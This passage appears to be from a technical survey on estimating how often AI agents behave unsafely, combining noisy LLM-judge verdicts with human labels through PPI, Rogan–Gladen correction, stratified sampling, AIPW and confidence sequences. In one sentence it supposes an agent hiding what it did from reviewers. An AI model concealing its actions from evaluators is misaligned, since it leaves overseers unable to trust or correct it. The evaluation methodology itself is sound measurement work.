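In the human-labelled sample, 3 of the 13 flagged runs were unsafe (23.1%), as was 1 of the 187 unflagged runs (0.53%). With a flag rate of 6.6%, the estimated unsafe rate is 0.066 × 0.231 + 0.934 × 0.0053, or 2.02%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Yiqun Chen, Lu and colleagues arrive at this estimate through the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate. The efficient one has the smallest possible variance, which sets a limit on how precise any well-behaved estimate can be in large samples. The estimator they build from it is:

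average of μ(Ẑ) over all runs + average of (Z − μ(Ẑ)) over the labelled runs

μ(Ẑ) is the chance that a run is unsafe given the judge's verdict, so μ(1) is precision and μ(0) is the miss share. When the evaluator estimates both values from the same labelled runs, the second average is zero, which leaves the formula used above. Plain PPI is the special case with μ(1) = 1 and μ(0) = 0, as if the judge were always right.

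For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the same large-sample variance as the efficient estimator. In the sample, PPI++ also gives 2.02%. The maximum likelihood estimate from the previous section has the same large-sample variance, which is why its standard error was about 0.9 points.

Yiqun Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a lower large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, in which case the variances are equal. The proof assumes a random labelled subset and a positive J. The ICML 2026 lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* makes a weaker claim, that the PPI approach is "often, though not always" more reliable. One clear exception is when the labelled subset has the wrong mix of safe and unsafe runs.

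Their simulations agree with the theory. Each simulation had 2,000 cases and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were each between 0.6 and 0.8. All the corrected 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, although the Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it more often than that when there were few labels. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the efficient estimator and PPI++ gave the shortest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When both were 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator and PPI++.

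The lowest true rate in the simulations was 10%, five times the rate in the running example. The judges were also much worse than the one in the example, which makes the Rogan–Gladen correction look worse than it would with a good judge.

The researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena on whether Claude Opus 4 gave a better answer than each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers, 414 to 494 per comparison. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled subset and repeated this 1,000 times.

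| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points | close to 90% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |

The uncorrected intervals had 0% coverage in several of these comparisons. The Rogan–Gladen intervals had perfect coverage because they spanned most of the possible range.

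PPI++ clearly performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction here, but the researchers did not compare either with human labels alone. With 41 to 49 human labels (ten per cent of the votes) and win rates all close to one half, a textbook 90% interval would be 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46 in one of the random splits, so in theory using them should help little. The PPI++ intervals are probably wider because the method estimates more quantities from so few labels.

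The efficient estimator has an advantage over PPI++ when the judge gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The evaluator can estimate the unsafe share separately at each score, while PPI++ assumes that the share rises linearly with the score. Yiqun Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three possible scores and a human rating on a continuous scale. Every corrected method had the right coverage, but estimating a separate average for each score gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between score and rating was not linear.

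A confidence score could help a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the example judge marks 200 of its 660 flags as confident, and 150 of those are truly unsafe, compared with only 20 of the other 460. In large samples, using three categories (confident flag, other flag and no flag) would multiply the effective number of labels by about 2.3, compared with 1.25 for the plain verdicts. With 200 labels the gain would be smaller, because only about four of them would be confident flags.

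### A limit on what any judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) proves that, given random samples and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. The small gain in the example is therefore not a flaw in PPI++. The paper's main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best method cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

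The evaluated model's score is the share of its responses that are correct or, in a safety test, safe. The judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the human label. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most two.

On a test of knowledge, this condition describes a judge that knows less than the new model it grades, which is the case that interests Dorner and colleagues. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, so its verdicts are of limited use.

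In safety evaluation, a judge can meet this condition even if it is far more capable than the agent. An agent that is unsafe in 2% of runs has a score of 98%, so a judge that agrees with humans on 94.8% of runs counts as less accurate than the agent. The limit applies whenever the judge's mistakes are at least as common as unsafe runs.

The judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe runs exactly when at most half of its flags are correct. Its mistakes are its false flags plus its misses, and the unsafe runs are its correct flags plus its misses. Both totals include the misses, so which total is larger depends only on whether there are more false flags or correct flags.

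The limit of two follows from this. For any judge with positive J:

ρ² = sensitivity × precision × (1 − θ/precision)/(1 − θ) × (1 − p/sensitivity)/(1 − p)

The last two factors are never more than 1, so ρ² is at most sensitivity times precision. If precision is at most one half, ρ² is also at most one half. In the example, sensitivity times precision is 0.22, close to the actual ρ² of 0.20.

The table shows how much 200 human labels would be worth if the judge had better specificity, with sensitivity held at 0.85, the true rate held at 2% and unlimited judge verdicts.

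| Specificity | Precision | Best λ | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 26% | 0.25 | 250 |
| 0.99 | 63% | 0.63 | 430 |
| 0.997 | 85% | 0.85 | 710 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1,310 |

A judge therefore needs a specificity of about 0.99 to save more than half of the labels for behaviour this rare. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. With a specificity of 0.99, the example judge would make 0.64 mistakes for every unsafe run, so the limit would be 3.1 and the actual multiplier would be 2.1.

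The limit does not apply when unsafe responses are common. In Gao's set of responses, 45% were harmful, and the HarmBench classifier mislabelled about 10% of the set. Its error rates imply a multiplier of about 2.9, but the same error rates would give 1.1 if the true rate were 2%. The judge therefore helps more in tests designed to provoke a lot of harmful behaviour than in tests where the behaviour is rare and people have to read many runs to find it.

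A judge that often agrees with humans may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, an unbiased judge can exist that saves no labels. For example, if 2% of runs are unsafe, a judge that flags 2% of runs at random would agree with humans on 96% of runs and report the right unsafe rate on average, but its flags would carry no information about which runs are unsafe.

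Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on knowledge questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, but not on safety benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, it was always below two. They report that gains in earlier studies of PPI in AI evaluation rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

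Better results than this limit may be possible where the proof's assumptions don't hold. The proof assumes uniform random sampling, so an evaluator who labels some kinds of runs more often may do better. It also assumes that the judge's verdict is the only information about a run. Finally, it covers only unbiased methods, so the constrained maximum likelihood method in the previous section could beat the limit if the evaluator's assumptions about the judge were correct.

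PPI++ has a similar limit with judges that give scores, but the condition for it is harder to meet because a score carries more information. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3.1-405B's probabilities for each MMLU answer instead of its single best answer, the multiplier rose in every case. It was below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, but slightly above two for Llama 3-70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge. The example judge with confident flags would also fall just outside the limit.

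### Intervals when unsafe runs are rare

The usual PPI++ interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the sample, the estimated standard error is 0.91 points, so the interval runs from 0.2% to 3.8%. *PPI++* proves that coverage approaches 95% as the samples grow. For rare behaviour, getting close to 95% requires many unsafe runs with human labels, however many runs the judge has labelled.

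In about 9% of studies with 200 labels and a true rate of 2%, people would find at most one unsafe run. The interval would then lie entirely below 2%, so its coverage could not exceed 91%. An interval from the human labels alone has the same problem. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate are too low, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

The worst case is a labelled subset with no unsafe runs. The covariance between human labels and flags is then zero, so the estimated λ is zero, and PPI++ would give an unsafe rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. This would happen in about 2% of studies if the true rate were 2%, and in about 82% if it were 0.1%.

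Yiqun Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the logit scale, which replaces a rate x with log(x/(1 − x)). This prevents the interval from going below zero and stretches its upper end:

logit(estimate) ± 1.96 × standard error / [estimate × (1 − estimate)]

Converting both ends back to rates gives an interval of 0.8% to 4.8% for the sample. This interval is better than the usual one, and it usually contains the true rate even if people found only one unsafe run. But it is undefined when the estimate is zero or negative. In Yiqun Chen and colleagues' hardest setting, with about 20 labels and a true rate of 10%, roughly one simulated study in eight would have no positive labels. The coverage they report in that setting depends on how they treated those studies.

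An exact binomial interval from the human labels still works in this case. If none of 200 labelled runs is unsafe, the interval is 0% to 1.8%. This narrowly excludes a true rate of 2%, but at that rate a subset with no unsafe runs is rare enough that the interval still has its stated coverage.

If people labelled 1,000 random runs, they would find about 20 unsafe ones, and the usual interval from human labels alone would have close to 95% coverage. When they find fewer than about ten, an evaluator should report an exact or Wilson interval from the human labels, even if the estimate comes from PPI++. This loses little precision. For the sample of 200, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, almost the same as the logit interval that used the judge's verdicts on 10,000 more runs.

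## How to choose which cases humans label

Every correction described so far depends on how the evaluator chose the labelled subset. PPI, for example, needs a random sample of the runs under evaluation. But evaluators often have people review only the cases the judge flagged, because they expect to find unsafe behaviour there.

### Verification bias

If people reviewed all 660 flagged runs in the example, they would find 170 unsafe ones. The evaluator would then know the judge's precision exactly but nothing about the other 9,340 runs. The unsafe rate could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all of those were safe, to 95.1%, if all were unsafe. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, call limits like these identification bounds, meaning the lowest and highest rates that fit the labels when the evaluator assumes nothing about the unreviewed cases.

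If people labelled only the runs that the judge had flagged, the judge's measured sensitivity would be 100%, because every unsafe run they found would be one it had flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which patients get the definitive examination.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers found suggest about 50 in that whole group. Scaling up both groups to cover all 500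 patients gives a sensitivity of 57%.

The mistake has been common in medicine. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

Statisticians can sometimes correct such a study afterwards. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several methods, all of which assume that the decision to examine a patient depended only on the test result. The equivalent assumption for a judge would fail if reviewers browsed the unflagged runs and labelled the ones that looked suspicious. The measured miss share would then probably be too high. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing which runs to label at random within each verdict.

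### Sampling by verdict

People label one random sample of flagged runs, which gives the judge's precision, and another of unflagged runs, which gives the miss share. The evaluator then combines them with the formula from the previous section:

θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × miss share

The difference is that the evaluator now decides how many runs of each kind to label, and the flag rate restores the correct proportions.

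In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. Two of the authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settled their disagreements. They found that 1 of the responses called unsafe was safe and 13 of those called safe were unsafe, so precision was 99% and the miss share was 13%.

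If this judge flagged 10% of a larger set, and again 99% of the flagged responses and 13% of the passed ones were unsafe, the true unsafe rate would be 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13, or about 22%. The judge would have passed more than half of the unsafe responses.

An evaluator who calculated the judge's error rates directly from the 200 responses would not notice this problem.

| | Directly from the 200 responses | Weighted for a 10% flag rate |
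|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 46% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Agreement with humans | 93% | 88% |

Flagged responses make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the larger set, so the direct calculation gives the unsafe responses the judge caught nine times the weight they should have relative to those it missed. Putting the direct figures into the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an unsafe rate of 10.2%, less than half the true rate.

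Kumar and colleagues report the 93% agreement and conclude that their harmful response rates are "mild under-estimates", but a miss share of 13% is not mild when the reported rates are low. Their training method cut the average harmful response rate on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%, a drop of 13.6 points, and they argue that the judge's errors make the method look less effective than it is. That would be true if the judge had the same sensitivity on both sets of responses. If the miss share were instead 13% on both, the true rates would be about 33.2% and 21.5%, a drop of only 11.7 points.

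The published check does not show which assumption is closer to the truth, because it pools responses from models with no safety training, standard training and the new method. Separate samples of unflagged responses from each of the three groups would have shown which.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) handles a similar design more carefully. It spreads its validation sample evenly across the judge's possible scores and warns that the resulting statistics describe that sample, not the judge's average agreement on the raw output.

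### How many flagged and unflagged runs to label

With n₁ labelled flagged runs and n₀ labelled unflagged runs, the variance of the estimated unsafe rate is:

A²/n₁ + B²/n₀

where A = p × √[precision × (1 − precision)] and B = (1 − p) × √[miss share × (1 − miss share)]. Each is the group's share of all runs multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels.

Moving one label from the flagged group to the unflagged group raises the first term by about A²/n₁² and lowers the second by about B²/n₀². At the best split these two changes are equal, because otherwise moving another label in one direction or the other would lower the sum of the terms. The ratio of n₁ to n₀ should therefore be A to B, a rule known as Neyman allocation.

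In the example, A is 0.0289 and B is 0.0528, so 200 labels should go to 71 flagged runs and 129 unflagged ones.

| Flagged runs labelled | Unflagged runs labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (expected from random sampling) | 187 | 0.89 points |
| 71 | 129 | 0.58 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 points |
| 150 | 50 | 0.78 points |
| 200 | 0 | cannot be estimated |

The best split gives the same standard error as about 590 random human labels without the judge. With random sampling, PPI++ with 200 human labels only matched the standard error of about 250. Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit does not apply to the split, because its sampling is not uniform.

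This gain is much bigger than the one Kim (2026) calculated for unequal sampling in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. She found that having humans review a larger share of the cases where the judge predicts their ratings poorly would save at most 12.9% of the labels. But her formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group. In the example, the variance of human labels is about 60 times as high for flagged runs as for unflagged runs.

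The evaluator does not know the precision or the miss share beforehand, but an equal split is almost as good as the best one here. An equal split does not always work this well. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to test questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated labelling 200 of them. Labelling equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points, while labelling in proportion to group size gave 2.46 and the best split gave 2.41. Most answers were in one group, so equal numbers wasted labels on the small ones. Flagged runs are also a small group in the running example, but labelling extra ones is worthwhile because they vary so much.

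It is risky to use an automatic scorer's confidence to decide how many human labels each group of cases gets. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, where people had labelled whether each answer's cited evidence supported it. They divided the answers into ten groups by automatic score and gave fewer labels to groups where the scores implied near-certainty. Compared with labelling in proportion to group size, this lowered the average squared error for 13 systems, by 49.5% in one case, but raised it by 71.7% for another system. That system's top group went from 25 labels to five because the scores implied that the evidence almost certainly supported those answers, but people found support for only 77% of the answers in the group.

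A safety evaluator who trusted a judge's confident "safe" verdicts could make the same mistake and label too few of the runs where the judge might have missed unsafe behaviour.

### When reviewers find no misses

The standard error of 0.58 points is less reassuring than it looks, because the evaluator should expect only about 0.4 misses among the 129 unflagged runs that people label. In about two thirds of studies, people would find none. Each miss they did find would represent about 72 runs and raise the estimated unsafe rate by 0.7 points.

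Finding no misses in 129 runs does not rule out misses among the 9,340. If the true miss share were m, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)¹²⁹. This falls to 5% when m is about 2.3%, so any miss share up to that level remains plausible. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed.

Suppose people find that 18 of the 71 flagged runs are unsafe and that all 129 unflagged runs are safe. The textbook 95% interval for the unsafe rate is 1.0% to 2.3%, but the formula treats the share of unflagged runs that are unsafe as known to be zero. If that share were really 1%, the unsafe rate would be 2.6%, outside this interval, and about 27% of studies would still find no unsafe runs among the 129 unflagged ones.

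An exact interval allows for misses that the sample did not happen to include. One simple version uses exact 97.5% limits for each group:

- Precision is between about 15% and 39%.
- The miss share is at most 2.8%.

The two statements are both true in at least 95% of studies. Putting the limits into the formula gives an unsafe rate between 1.0% and 5.2%. Having people label 200 random runs without the judge gives a range about as wide, from 0.8% to 5.0%. Sampling by verdict gives a more accurate estimate on average, but in this case it is no better at ruling out a high unsafe rate. To rule out a miss share above 0.5%, people would have to read about 600 unflagged runs and find no misses.

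Choi and colleagues also give a limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that holds for any judge and any sample size. Its margin would be 11 points on either side of the estimate, which is far too wide for measuring rare behaviour.

Estimates of the judge's sensitivity are even more fragile. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of five would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors examined 10% of them, mostly those with high test scores. The 95% intervals for the test's corrected AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the time. When doctors examined 60% of people but almost none with low scores, the intervals contained it 67% of the time. Reviewing more cases helps only if enough of them are cases the test did not flag.

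The same caution applies to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), where a judge identified sensitive diagnoses in text written by medical language models. A human annotator checked 300 random outputs and found that 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, but found no missed diagnoses among the other 249 outputs. The judge could still miss diagnoses in about 1.2% of the outputs it marks negative, which would put its sensitivity at about 91% rather than 100%. This is a fairly strong result because the sample was random and diagnoses were common enough for the judge to find 32 of them.

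### Known audit probabilities

Evaluators may want to base a run's chance of human review, or audit, on more than the judge's verdict. For example, they might audit long runs more often, or runs in which the agent sent an email. Any such rule can give an unbiased estimate if every run's chance of being audited is known and above zero.

Inverse-probability weighting divides each human label by the probability of auditing that run. Let φ be the audit probability, let R = 1 if someone reviews the run and 0 otherwise, and let Z = 1 if the run is unsafe. The estimate is:

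average over all runs of R × Z/φ

In the example, humans audit 71 of the 660 flagged runs and 129 of the 9,340 unflagged ones, so a flagged run has a 10.8% chance of being audited and an unflagged run has a 1.4% chance. Each audited run found to be unsafe therefore counts as about 9 unsafe runs if it was flagged and about 72 if it was not.

This estimate can be noisy because the number of unsafe runs reviewed varies by chance. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) reduces the noise. It extends the efficient estimator from the previous section to unequal audit probabilities, and μ, the predicted chance that a run is unsafe, can now draw on anything the evaluator knows about the run as well as the judge's verdict:

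average over all runs of [ μ + (R/φ) × (Z − μ) ]

R/φ averages 1 over repeated audits, so each run's contribution averages μ + (Z − μ) = Z, whatever the prediction μ was, as long as the run's own label did not help to produce it. Evaluators usually meet this condition by cross-fitting, which means splitting the runs into groups and predicting each group from labels in the others. Plain PPI is essentially the case where every run has the same audit probability and μ is the judge's verdict.

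Kim uses the same estimator under its other name, the doubly robust estimator. In most studies with missing data, researchers have to estimate both the predictions and the probability of observing each case, and the method works if either is right. An evaluator who sets the audit probabilities knows them, so the method works even if the predictions are wrong.

The judge's predictions reduce the standard error most when unsafe behaviour is common. If half of 10,000 runs were unsafe and each run had a 2% chance of a human audit, simple weighting would have a standard error of about 5.0 points. AIPW with the example judge would reduce it to 2.1. At the original unsafe rate of 2%, with the unequal audit probabilities above, AIPW would reduce the standard error only from 0.60 to 0.56 points.

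Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend random human audits with AIPW as the default for agent evaluations when there is a budget for human labels. Their main argument is that the evaluator controls the sampling, whereas methods that rely on the judge's error rates need assumptions about the judge's behaviour. This is persuasive, but it holds only if the evaluator follows the sampling plan. If reviewers skip half of the longest runs they draw, the true audit probability for those runs is half the value used in the formula, and the estimate will undercount unsafe behaviour in them.

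### Labelling in two waves

An evaluator who does not know where human labels are most useful can start with a pilot. People label a first batch of cases, and the evaluator uses the results to decide how to divide the second batch.

Using pilot results to allocate further labels creates a new source of bias if the evaluator averages all the labels in each group, including those from the pilot. Suppose the pilot finds no misses among the unflagged runs. The estimated variance of that group is then zero, so the allocation rule sends few or no further labels there, and the pilot's low result largely determines the average. If the pilot instead finds several misses, the rule sends many more labels to the group, which tend to pull a high estimate back down. As a result, the estimated miss share is too low on average.

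Liu and colleagues measured the effect on their 19 systems, with 250 labels each. When they used the pilot to allocate the second wave of labels and then averaged all the labels, the bias reached 1.83 points and the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. A more cautious version moved only halfway towards the allocation calculated from the pilot. It lowered the average squared error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with an allocation based on scores alone, but its intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

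They also tried an unbiased method, which counts the pilot runs as known and uses the second wave only to estimate the rest. For every system, this method had a larger average squared error than a single proportional wave when its allocations were learned from the pilot. The second wave alone had to represent nearly all the runs, so the pilot labels contributed very little.

Ameur and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing in advance which runs belong to each wave and weighting every label by the audit probability for its wave. In their simulations with 20,000 runs, the two-wave design had little benefit, with a variance 7.6% above the best possible, compared with 7.7% for uniform auditing. The two-wave figure fell to 1.8% only with 500,000 runs.

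The potential gain is larger in the running example, where uniform auditing has more than twice the variance of the best split. But labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs achieves nearly all of that gain without a pilot. An evaluator who uses a pilot should set a minimum audit probability for unflagged runs, so that they keep checking for misses even if the pilot happens to find none.

### Checking the results as labels arrive

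A standard 95% interval has its stated coverage when the number of human labels is fixed in advance. If a developer instead checks the interval as labels arrive and stops once it falls below a safety limit, the result is more likely to be misleading, because each check is another opportunity for the interval to fall below the limit by chance.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated the interval after every run. The standard intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. An alternative called a confidence sequence did so in 99.5%.

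A confidence sequence works like a series of bets against each possible value of the unsafe rate. For a candidate rate θ, each new run contributes:

W = μ − θ + (R/φ) × (Z − μ)

If θ is the true rate, W averages zero, so betting that it will be positive or negative is a fair game. The bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1 + λW after each run, or by 1 − λW when betting the other way, where λ is the size of the bet. In a fair game, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% confidence sequence therefore discards any θ for which the bettor's money has reached 20 units. This guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop.

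The resulting intervals are wider than the standard ones. The bets must also be smaller than the lowest audit probability, so the interval is likely to narrow slowly if people review few of the unflagged runs. The guarantee requires the agent to stay the same and the tasks to be independent draws, so it does not cover an agent that the developer updates partway through, or sampling without replacement from a small benchmark. An evaluator who can wait for all the labels will usually do better to fix the number of labels in advance and calculate one interval.

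### Several runs of the same task

The formulas so far assume that labelled runs are independent, but runs of the same task often succeed or fail together, and so do tasks based on the same software repository or simulated office.

When several labelled runs come from the same task, a standard adjustment multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (c − 1)r, where c is the number of labelled runs per task and r is the correlation between labels within a task. If 200 labels came from 20 tasks with 10 runs each, and r were 0.3, the variance would be 3.7 times as large, and the labels would be worth about 54 independent ones. Labelling one run from each of 200 tasks would avoid this increase without any extra labels.

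Clustering also weakens the evidence when people find no misses. If the 129 unflagged runs came from 13 tasks, and the task alone determined whether the judge missed unsafe behaviour, the evaluator would have only 13 independent observations. The upper limit on the miss share would rise from 2.3% to about 21%.

Ignoring that tasks share a repository can also produce false differences between agents. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with 10 tasks each. Tests that treated the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. When the tests treated each repository as a single unit, this fell to 3.5%, below the intended limit of 5%.

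### Errors in the human labels

All these methods estimate the share of runs that people would call unsafe. If the people are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not correct it.

Small reviewer errors matter a great deal when unsafe behaviour is rare. If reviewers recognised every unsafe run but also called 1% of safe runs unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate in the example would rise from 2% to 3%. Among the 129 unflagged runs, they would report, on average, about 1.3 false misses and 0.4 real ones, so about three in four apparent misses would be reviewer mistakes.

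It therefore makes sense to reread every apparent miss, but the second review should also include a random sample of the runs that the first reviewer called safe. An evaluator who rereads only the apparent misses can remove false alarms but can't find unsafe runs that the first reviewer overlooked. This is verification bias again, with the first reviewer in place of the judge.

Rereading only the cases where the judge and the reference label disagree has a similar flaw. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used an automatic reference label that recorded whether an answer repeated a planted false claim. Humans reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in 2 the reference label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. This is good evidence that the reference label was too narrow for the task. But such a review can only change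 labels in the judge's favour, so an evaluator who used it to update the judge's measured accuracy would also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

The usual way to measure human error is to have two people label the same cases independently. If each wrongly flags 1% of safe runs and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2% of safe runs and both wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000. A third person can then correct most of the errors by settling the disagreements.

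Disagreement is much more common than that in published work on agents. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged whether a phone-operating agent's next action was safe, unsafe or useless, and agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether an agent's message leaked sensitive information.

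Tamber and colleagues' annotators also marked whether a response left out relevant information. They agreed on 75.8% of these labels, but marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses. These figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time. One likely cause is that the annotators saw the two responses they were comparing but not the agent's full record, so they often could not know what was missing. Giving reviewers the full record would probably help more than adding reviewers.

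Flagged and unflagged runs should also go through the same review procedure. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for patients who test positive than for those who test negative makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An evaluator would create the same problem by sending flagged runs to experts and giving the rest a quick read. Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers, as Kumar and colleagues did, makes it easier to treat all runs the same way.

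Independent readers can still make the same mistake, for example because the rule is ambiguous or the agent hid what it did. Tamber and colleagues collected extra labels when annotators reached no clear majority, which helps with close cases but does not catch errors that everyone shares. To find those errors, an evaluator would have to check a random sample, including cases on which the readers agreed, by a more thorough method, such as having specialists replay the agent's actions.

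## When a judge's error rates differ between agents

A developer who tests a new agent every few weeks would like to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every later agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this because it needs no human labels for the new agent's runs. But it gives the right answer only if the judge's error rates on those runs are the same as on the labelled ones.

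### What reuse assumes

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict, Ẑ, depends only on the true label, Z. Pr(Ẑ | Z) is therefore the same in the labelled subset and the new evaluation, but the share of unsafe cases, Pr(Z), can change. They consider this realistic because evaluators normally keep the same judge and prompt, while the labelled subset comes from an earlier evaluation with a different unsafe rate.

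Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with old labels does not have this freedom, because the average gap between human labels and flags changes with the unsafe rate. Suppose the only labels come from the example agent, with its unsafe rate of 2%, and the evaluator tests a second agent whose true rate is 6%. The judge flags 9.8% of the second agent's runs. With very large samples, the methods would give these estimates:

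| Method, using the first agent's labels | Estimate for the second agent |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.0% |
| PPI | 5.2% |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.25) | 2.8% |

PPI++ is the most precise of the three when the labels come from the agent under test. With old labels, its estimates show only one fifth of the difference between the two agents.

Fiedler works out what weight would fix this. With labels from agent C, the PPI++ estimate for agent A is:

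θ(C) + λ × (p(A) − p(C))

If the judge's error rates are the same on both agents, the difference in flag rates is J times the difference in unsafe rates. The estimate is then right on average only if λ = 1/J, which is 1.25 in the example. This gives 2% + 1.25 × 3.2 points, or 6%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

When all the estimates come from the same labelled subset, the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen correction. In that case θ(C) equals (p(C) + specificity − 1)/J, so p(C) cancels and leaves (p(A) + specificity − 1)/J. An evaluator therefore can't get the precision of PPI++ while reusing old labels.

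The two weights differ because the gap between the flag rates has a different cause in each case. When both rates come from one agent, the gap is due to chance, so PPI++ shrinks it. When they come from two agents, part of the gap is real and the judge's errors have already shrunk that part, so the correction has to enlarge the gap. This also enlarges any part of the gap caused by a difference in the judge's error rates between the agents.

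### How agents differ

A judge's error rates can differ between agents even if it cannot identify the agent it is grading, because some kinds of run are harder to judge than others and agents produce them in different proportions. This can happen even if, as Ameur and colleagues assume, the judge treats the same kind of run in the same way whichever agent produced it.

A judge's error rates may depend on the length of the run. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with expert labels on whether web agents had completed their tasks. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of those verdicts, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. When that analysis corrected each agent's success rate using the judges' error rates on the other agents, the corrected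 rates ranged from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 too low.

Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they warn that it does not show that length alone causes the fall. Lù and colleagues break down their results by benchmark and also find large differences. One judge, AER-C, recognised 83.2% of successes on WebArena but 42.3% on WorkArena++, a set of complex office tasks. These benchmarks differ in much more than length. On WebArena, a judge also ranked an agent based on Qwen above one based on GPT-4o, while the experts ranked them the other way round. These results are good evidence that judges' error rates can vary greatly between runs, but they all concern task success, so they do not show how much a safety judge's error rates would vary.

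A judge's error rate also depends on how an agent fails or succeeds. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, examined phone-operating agents' runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, the most common cause of error was relying too heavily on the last screenshot and missing a task the agent had completed earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, most errors came from accepting work that was incomplete or broke a condition of the task. GPT-5-mini would therefore probably underrate an agent that keeps going after it has finished, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B would overrate one that stops too early.

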